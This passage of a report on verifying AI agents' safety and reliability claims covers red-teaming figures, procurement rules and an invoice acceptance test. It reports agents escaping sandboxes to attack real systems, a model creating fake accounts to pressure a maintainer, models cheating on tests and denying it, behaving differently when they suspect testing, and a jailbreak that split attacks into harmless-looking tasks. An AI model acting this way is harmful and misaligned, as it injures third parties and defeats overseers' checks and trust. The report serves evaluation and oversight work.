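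Attackers can keep trying, so even a very low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring. In Gray Swan's November competition, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another useful measure is how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI has estimated this cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. An attacker with more money or a better method might still break the safeguards that withstood these tests.

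Gray Swan has several commercial interests in this field. According to Faisal, it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is building 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, whose models took the first four places in the cheating test.

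None of this shows that the results are biased. Google's models did best on prompt injection, and Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner, had the worst result. But Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. An independent laboratory could rerun a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

### Tests that reached real organisations

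The value of a safety test depends on the conditions in which it is run, and in 2026 several testers turned out to be wrong about those conditions. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that should have been offline and attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

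Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and the model got into a real security company's database.

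Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it left out some runs that also had internet access. A second search started from about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. When a vendor reports how many incidents it has found, a buyer should also ask which runs it searched.

AISI's own incident was different because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its normal practice in cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted,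 and concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Most readers of a system card would accept a statement such as "The model had no internet access" without question. A vendor should be able to show how it checked, for example with a record of the test environment's network traffic. AISI had been right about the connection, but it had relied on the model to stay within the exercise.

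Anthropic argues that Claude is unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, because in these tests it was told to attack something and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents against the safeguards on its products. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's own replays. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, and the FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

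Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, but a clean result on the expanded tests still won't cover situations that nobody has thought of.

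### When the agent suspects a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview. These figures come from different tests, so the difference may not measure how much the models changed.

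A good result is much less informative if the agent considered that it might be in a test, even though it may not have been sure or acted differently because of it. Suppose an agent gets through 1,000 scenarios without a breach. That would normally put its breach rate below about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But if it suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, and behaved safely because of that, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Forty clean runs are compatible with a breach rate as high as 7%.

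This problem also applies to the sandbox results. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

A model's ability to detect tests casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. A learner who drives well with an examiner in the car may still speed when alone, but one who runs a red light during the test should fail. A developer could object that a model attacked a simulated target because it treated the attack as harmless, and that it would not attack a real one.

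Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this objection at AISI. Their technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, describes 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that measure whether a model will attack people or organisations unrelated to its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

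In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to Claude's belief that everything was simulated. It later reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model's actions hardly changed. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Some evidence points the other way, since Mythos 5 did stop when the proof was unambiguous, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

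Newer models do better in these tests, but the reason is disputed. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions roughly 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether such improvements come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. The test results alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

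Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough either. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI caught each of five leading models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when questioned. Logs of real work are better evidence because the agent has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that oversight should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual introduction, live monitoring and incident response. A vendor that has sold an agent for six months could search the agent's logs for the same breaches it looked for in the sandbox and publish both rates.

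### A warning that an outsider supported

Developers also make claims about how dangerous their models are. OpenAI rated the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level on its scale. Such a rating can count against a product, but it will also attract some customers, because a dangerous model is usually a powerful one. Outside checks are therefore as useful for these claims as for claims that a model is harmless.

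*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports a test of both models on AISI's hardest simulated company network. Both compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI judged that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

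The conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence that they would succeed against a company with an alert security team. It isn't evidence that they would attack anyone unprompted, or that OpenAI's product would help a customer carry out an attack.

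Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability can go out of date quickly. No model beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026. An agent vendor that reassured customers that spring with a test of the underlying model would have needed to repeat the test each time it switched models.

### What certificates attest

Vendors often offer a certificate in place of test results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has made somebody responsible for its AI systems, assessed their risks and kept reviewing its controls. This is useful because a company that does none of it will probably handle incidents badly. But the audit doesn't measure how an agent behaves. In principle, a company could hold the certificate while selling an agent that broke its limits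 in 39% of tests, if the company had identified the risk and documented a process for dealing with it.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for AI agents, introduced this standard in 2025 specifically for agents. It combines a review of a company's policies and controls with technical tests of the agent, including attempts to manipulate it. Companies have to repeat the tests regularly. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has reason to make the tests demanding, though it also gains customers by certifying more agents. Buyers should ask for the results behind the certificate, including the version of the agent, the number of attempts and the number of failures.

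The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has serious gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one. It also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

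These gaps in the standard are not evidence that any evaluator has taken advantage of them, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports while depending on Anthropic for access. Developers also set their own conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they are evaluating, which removes one conflict of interest but not the dependence on access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the field. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help only with independence.

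## Buyers' trials, contracts and procurement rules

An outside evaluation or certificate covers an agent as someone else set it up. A buyer will connect the agent to different records and give it different permissions and tasks, any of which can change how often it fails. The surest way to find out how well it will perform is to test it on those tasks before paying for it.

### How organisations evaluate agents

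Buyers evaluate agents in five common ways, which differ mainly in how much the vendor controls. With a questionnaire, the vendor controls everything except the questions. Written answers are still useful because the buyer can attach them to the contract. In a demonstration, the vendor usually chooses the tasks, so the buyer learns more by bringing a few of its own on the day.

In a pilot, the agent does real work for a few weeks in one part of the organisation. Pilots reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a supplier who sends invoices as photographs. But employees tend to fix the agent's mistakes as they go, and almost any result can look promising if nobody has set a standard beforehand.

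In a side-by-side trial, two agents, or an agent and the current staff, handle the same cases. Using the same cases matters a lot when the difference in performance is small. If two agents score 87% and 83% on separate batches of 300 invoices, luck could easily explain the gap. But if both handle the same 300 invoices, there might be 30 that only one agent gets right, with agent A right on 21 and agent B on 9. Two equally good agents would split those 30 at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

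In an acceptance test, the buyer and vendor agree on a pass mark in advance, and the buyer accepts or pays for the agent only if it passes. This kind of test takes the most preparation but leaves the least room for argument.

Tim Sanders of the software-review company G2 told CIO Dive that vendors' reliability statistics were hard to rely on, because a product can work well in the lab and then meet messier conditions. Eden Zoller of the research firm Omdia added that agents need longer tests than older AI, across many scenarios. These are analysts' opinions, and the better evidence comes from governments, because no audit office reviews how private companies buy software.

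### An audit of federal buyers

The most useful audit is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, with 44 related contracts and agreements, and also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce.

Officials at all five agencies had trouble working out how to test AI, both before and after buying it. On one project, the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too few technical experts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract's terms did not let FEMA require testing after the purchase.

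Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, began without well-defined requirements. Its officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables and are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. Maven also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. This is a good approach for any buyer that can afford it.

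Even when agencies evaluated a product properly, they often kept no record of what they learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. The department did not document any lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another year.

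GAO chose these purchases to cover a range of situations, so they can't show how common the problems are. The contracts date from 2018 to early 2025, and most of the products analysed images or text rather than acting on their own. Agents would probably have been harder to test.

### What the rules require buyers to test

Most of the contracts in the audit predate the current federal guidance, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). This memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies advertise from 30 September 2025, with exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". GAO's summary describes this testing as something agencies are "encouraged" to do, which suggests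 that the phrase gives them considerable discretion. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate the product regularly, for example every three or six months.

The most valuable rule in M-25-22 is that an agency doing an independent evaluation must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to it, which makes it much harder for the vendor to tune its agent to the test. However, the agency can let the vendor run the tests if the agency watches closely and, if practicable, gets enough detail to verify or reproduce the results. An agency that is short of experts will probably choose this option, and may then have little evidence beyond the vendor's claims.

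M-25-22, the US government's memo on buying AI, doesn't set a pass mark for tests or a minimum number of cases or repeated runs. It only encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the earlier version when a new one performs badly. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, so the rules might not cover an agent added to office software as a new feature.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since written more specific contract terms in an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers agentic systems and overrides any conflicting terms of service. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can run automated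 assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use at any time.

An agency that doesn't use these rights to test will still be relying on the vendor's assurance that it made "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer accurately. The list of factors is also vague. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing for bias but does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An agency and a vendor would find it very difficult to agree on a pass mark for something neither can define.

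The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), intends to evaluate the security of commercial AI systems and develop methods that others can use. NIST also has an initiative on agent standards that prioritizes security evaluations, agents' identity and how well agents work with other systems. This work should help buyers check safety claims, but it won't show whether an agent can do a particular job, and NIST does not require buyers to test anything. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex.

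Most public bodies in the UK outside Scotland buy AI under the Procurement Act 2023, a general procurement law. As passed, the Act requires them to set at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and to assess the supplier against them at least once a year. A department could choose an agent's error rate as an indicator, but the Act does not require it to.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public bodies a contract template, which the Commission calls a working document and not its official position. The clauses are voluntary, and private companies can use them too, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. According to datenrecht's *Take-Aways (AI)*, they require a supplier of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to document how it manages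 risks, maintain technical documentation and ensure human oversight. A light version covers other systems, which would probably include an agent that processes invoices.

A supplier could carry out all three duties without showing how often its product fails, so a buyer who wants a minimum success rate should write one into the contract. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticizes the commentary accompanying the clauses for doing little to explain how to apply them.

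### Agent Reliability Profiles

US banks have had less guidance on agents since April 2026, when regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard document to help fill the gap. The draft's lead author, Mike Hsu, used to run the agency that supervises national banks, and the nonprofit MLCommons sponsors the project.

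A Profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up. It claims that the agent works reliably within four stated limits. The draft's example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering.

| Limit | What the example Profile states |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works through each alert, and an analyst approves every outcome |
| Setting | Alerts about retail customers, for two kinds of suspicious pattern |
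| Actions | It may read records, analyse them, draft and recommend. It may not close a case, freeze an account or file a report with the authorities |
| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data and a record of each run |

The draft keeps each measure separate. The institution sets minimum results, called floors, before the test runs begin. In the example, the agent must never attempt a prohibited action or put a made-up fact in anything it drafts. If it misses a floor, the bank cannot issue the Profile, however good the agent's average is. The example Profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change materially.

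A bank could truthfully say that its agent has a Profile when nobody has tested it, because at Level 1 the bank compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2 the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does. Anyone relying on a Profile should ask for its overall level, which is the lowest that the bank has reached on any of the four limits.

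The draft is strongest on human approval. If analysts approve every recommendation within two seconds and never change one, the agent is in effect working alone, and the draft would classify it that way regardless of its settings. Banks would have to check how long approvals take and how often analysts edit or reject recommendations. They could also plant harmless errors and count how many the analysts catch.

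Nobody has yet shown that two banks would describe the same agent in the same way, or that a good Profile predicts fewer incidents. The draft lists both as matters to test. It also doesn't specify how many times to repeat each test, so a buyer has to decide that before starting.

### An acceptance test for an invoice agent

Suppose a company that receives 2,000 invoices a month is considering an agent to process them. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then schedules the payment or passes the invoice to staff. The vendor advertises that the agent handles 95% of invoices correctly without human help.

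The vendor proposes a trial of 50 invoices, and the agent gets 45 right. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of successes, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96. With $p=0.9$ and $n=50$, this gives $0.871 \pm 0.085$, or about 79% to 96%. The result is compatible with the vendor's claim, but also with an agent that gets one invoice in five wrong.

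Claims of higher success rates need many more test cases. An agent with a 99% success rate has a $0.99^n$ chance of getting $n$ invoices right in a row, which drops below 5% at $n=299$. Supporting a claim of at least 99% therefore takes about 300 invoices without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 473 invoices, and one that allows two needs 628.

Such a test is hard on the vendor. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% would fail the 300-invoice version about 95% of the time, and even one at 99.9% would fail about a quarter of the time. A vendor should therefore agree only to a pass mark somewhat below the rate it believes its agent achieves.

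The company decides on 300 invoices, and the test goes as follows.

1. **Set the standard.** The company and the vendor write down what counts as right: the correct supplier, amount, tax, account and date, the correct decision on whether to pay, and no changes to other records. They also agree the pass marks.
2. **Draw the cases.** The company picks 300 invoices at random from the past year, so the sample has its usual mix of easy and awkward ones. It doesn't show them to the vendor in advance. Two employees separately work out the right answer for each, because the original entries may contain mistakes.
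3. **Add dangerous cases.** The company prepares 100 altered invoices, including duplicates, changed bank details and hidden text telling the agent to skip its checks. It scores these separately, since a random sample might contain none.
4. **Run the agent safely.** The agent works in a copy of the accounting system that cannot send money. It has the same version, settings and permissions that it would have in service.
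5. **Log every human action.** The log links each correction, approval and answered question to an invoice, whether the person works for the company or the vendor. The vendor also has to disclose which of its employees and contractors can see or change the work.
6. **Repeat some cases.** The agent processes 50 of the ordinary invoices five times each, and the company restores the database before every run. This measures pass^5, the chance that the agent succeeds in all five runs.

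Running 60 invoices five times each gives much weaker evidence than running 300 different ones, because an agent that always misreads one supplier's layout will make the same mistake on all five runs.

| Standard agreed before the test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of ordinary invoices right with no human action | 249 of 300 (83%) | Pass |
| At most 5% of ordinary invoices wrong without anyone noticing | 9 of 300 (3%) | Pass |
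| At least 70% of repeated invoices right in all five runs | 39 of 50 (78%) | Pass |
| No payment on any altered invoice | 2 payments in 100 | Fail |

The remaining 42 ordinary invoices needed a person. Staff corrected 24, and the agent rightly passed 18 to them.

The agent fails the test because it scheduled two payments to changed bank accounts, which an average of the four results would have hidden. Instead of rejecting the agent outright, the company could use ordinary software to send every change of bank details to staff, so that the agent cannot pay a new account, and then repeat the test with new altered invoices. Even if the agent made no errors on 100 of these invoices, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

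The vendor's 95% is clearly too high for this company, since the interval around 83% runs from 78% to 87%. But the agent may still be worth buying. While working out the right answers, the two employees found that the company's staff had originally got 12 of the 300 invoices wrong. The agent got 9 wrong without anyone noticing. The difference is too small to show that the agent is better, but it shows no sign of being worse.

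The agreement should also specify whether the measured rate or the lower end of its interval has to reach the pass mark. Otherwise the two sides could disagree about whether the agent passed, because its measured rate of 83% is above the 80% mark but the lower end of the interval is 78%.

### Contract terms after the sale

A test result applies only to the version of the agent tested, and the vendor may change the model a month later. Buyers therefore need contract terms that let them recheck the vendor's claims. The GSA clause is a useful starting point, as *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues, although few private buyers have the government's bargaining power.

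The clause requires vendors to provide a summary of the agent's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The record of human access is especially valuable because it could reveal hidden human work like that which prosecutors allege at Nate. But the requirement covers only what the system records, and a vendor that lacks the feature can promise to develop it. Zava sensibly suggests asking for a summary during the pilot and checking what is missing.

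Vendors must also tell the agency within seven days if they identify a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its safeguards. A vendor could avoid this duty by not monitoring its product, so a private contract should also require regular monitoring.

Before replacing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. The company in the example could repeat its acceptance test during that period. It should include some new invoices in the test, because a vendor that hosts the agent may have kept copies of the old ones.

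Many agent vendors use another company's model and can't control when that company retires it. The GSA clause requires these vendors to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and to make best efforts to provide access to the replacement. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which gave vendors and their customers 61 days to choose a replacement, test it and switch.

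The right to retest should cover the agent in service, as the GSA clause does, not just a demonstration copy. The company might test 100 fresh invoices every three months. That would reveal a fall in the success rate from 83% to 65%, but it could easily miss a fall to 78%, so the company should also retest after every major change.

These rights are of little use unless a bad result has consequences for the vendor. A contract can hold back part of the price until the agent passes, reduce the fee while it falls short, require a return to the previous version, and let the buyer end the agreement. Outcome-based pricing is a weak substitute if the vendor decides what counts as an outcome. When an agency terminates for cause, the GSA clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $200,000 order, the vendor would owe at most $50,000,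 even if removing the system cost $80,000.

### Buyers who cannot afford a full test

This is a lot to ask of a small company. If two employees each work out the right answers for 300 invoices, at five minutes per invoice, they will need 50 hours in total. At $40 an hour, that costs $2,000, not including setting up the test system. This is cheap for a company with 2,000 invoices a month, since even a 3% error rate means about 720 wrong invoices a year. A company with 40 invoices a month would need more than seven months of invoices for the test, which could cost more than the agent would save.

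A company that small can still collect evidence as it works. The agent could propose each payment while an employee checks it and keeps a tally. After eight months the company would have more than 300 cases at little extra cost, provided the employee really did check them. The company could also block the agent from paying new bank accounts, which would protect it from one of the most expensive mistakes without requiring any statistics.

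Buyers could also share the cost of testing. GSA runs performance tests on the models in USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that independent assessors run different institutions' agents through the same environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time. This could help banks that lack the resources to evaluate agents themselves. A trade association could arrange similar tests of invoice agents. If 200 small companies paid $250 each, the association would have $50,000 for a much better test than any of them could run alone.

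Each member could then try the agent on about 50 of its own invoices, in case it fails on something unusual such as handwritten delivery notes. Fifty invoices are enough to reveal a large drop in the success rate but far too few to confirm a rate of 99%.

Governments could help by publishing what they have learned from buying AI. M-25-22 directed GSA to build an online collection of tools, resources and contract language for buying AI, but only executive branch agencies can use it. GAO reviewed four agencies and found in April 2026 that none systematically collected lessons to put there. All four agreed to start.

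## Surveys and experiments on how claims shape the sense of risk

Buyers who have tested an agent on their own invoices don't need to rely on what others say about it, but most people will never run such a test. They judge how capable and dangerous agents are from product names, advertisements and headlines, and inflated claims could distort that judgement in at least four ways.

| Possible distortion | Evidence |
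|---|---|
| Users supervise a system less because its name or marketing implies that it works alone | Shown for drivers' beliefs about what is safe, but largely argued for AI agents |
| The public fears an imagined system and overlooks present failures | Argued, though experiments on warnings of catastrophe found no such effect |
| People who have seen exaggeration exposed dismiss real dangers | Argued, with some suggestive cases |
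| Talk of autonomous agents hides the people responsible | Good evidence that observers have mistaken human influence for agents' own conduct, but only argument that anyone escaped blame as a result |

### What drivers thought Autopilot allowed

Carmakers were selling partial automation years before companies sold AI agents, so the oldest evidence concerns driving. *Autonowashing* (2020), by Liza Dixon, then a doctoral researcher, proposed its title as a term modelled on "greenwashing". According to Gizmodo Australia, Dixon's term applies when the way the media and marketing present a car's automation doesn't match what the technology can do or how much human supervision it needs. The definition also suits AI agents because it covers journalists as well as sellers.

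The best evidence that names matter comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. *What's in a name?* (2020) reports its 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five systems, picked at random, and gave the system's name but not the manufacturer's. All five systems could steer and control speed, but the driver had to supervise them constantly.

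According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. About 800 interviews covered each name, so the margin of error on the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist is only about five points. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

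The drivers also underrated Cadillac's Super Cruise. It got the lowest figure of the three, although it was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, on certain motorways and with a camera tracking the driver's eyes. A name can therefore make people underrate a system as well as overrate it.

Random assignment makes the survey close to an experiment, but many drivers had surely heard of Autopilot already, so their answers reflect Tesla's publicity as well as the name. The survey also measured opinions, and a driver who thinks it is safe to let go of the wheel may never do it.

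After a five-day hearing in 2025, a California administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), refers to "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. Tesla stopped using the term and avoided the sales suspension. The ruling does not establish that the name made anyone drive less carefully.

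The same could happen with agents, since a vendor may advertise an "AI employee" while its terms of service tell customers to check everything. Mistakes might last longer, because a wrong entry in the accounts may go unnoticed for months, whereas a driver can see the car drifting out of its lane. But we can't tell from the driving survey how much a label changes what office workers do. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did, perhaps simply because they had learned what it does well.

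A company could test the effect of a label cheaply by randomly dividing its staff into two groups and giving both the same 100 drafts from the same agent to check, with ten planted errors among them. It would tell one group that the agent was "autonomous" and the other that it was a drafting assistant. If the first group caught an average of five errors and the second an average of eight, calling the agent autonomous would have raised the average number of missed errors from two to five.

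### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Some critics argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then asked them about various risks.

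The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, and Gilardi said the public needs to understand both.

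*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that any bias on Hoes's part would probably have favoured the opposite finding, since she described the catastrophic risks as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The essay also makes the stronger claim that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry more about others. The experiments don't establish that, since concern about present harms stayed high rather than rising.

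A big fall in concern would have been hard to miss in a sample this large. However, reading a few headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The experiments also measured what individuals said they worried about. People can easily worry about both extinction and faulty benefit decisions, but a legislature that spends its only hearing of the month on the first has no time left for the second. The experiments did not test the effect of vendor advertising, which is more likely to reassure people than to frighten them.

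Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing about campaigning, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. In their account, concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people most. It is evidence about which messages work, and is little help in judging which dangers are greatest.

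### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

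Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, and called the operation the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". But it also reported that people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take.

Human involvement can look very different depending on how it is measured. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time, but if every attack needed this approval, the human intervention rate was 100%.

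The 80–90% figure also referred to different things at different times. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities, testified to Congress under oath in December 2025. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he applied the figure in writing to the campaign's tasks, but when speaking he applied it to work that had "previously required humans." If AI handled a campaign's 90 quick scans but not its ten difficult decisions, the campaign could be 90% automated by the first measure and much less by the second.

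Neither version seems to include the software that coordinated the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called building that software the hardest part. He thought the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The article opens by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had said that most of the attempts failed.

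Most of the criticism concerned missing evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of the attackers' computers) that others can search for in their own systems. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these, organisations couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group, and that no government had publicly confirmed the identification.

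Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much harsher, telling a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and Graham used the episode in testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. That motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack happened differently from how Anthropic described it.

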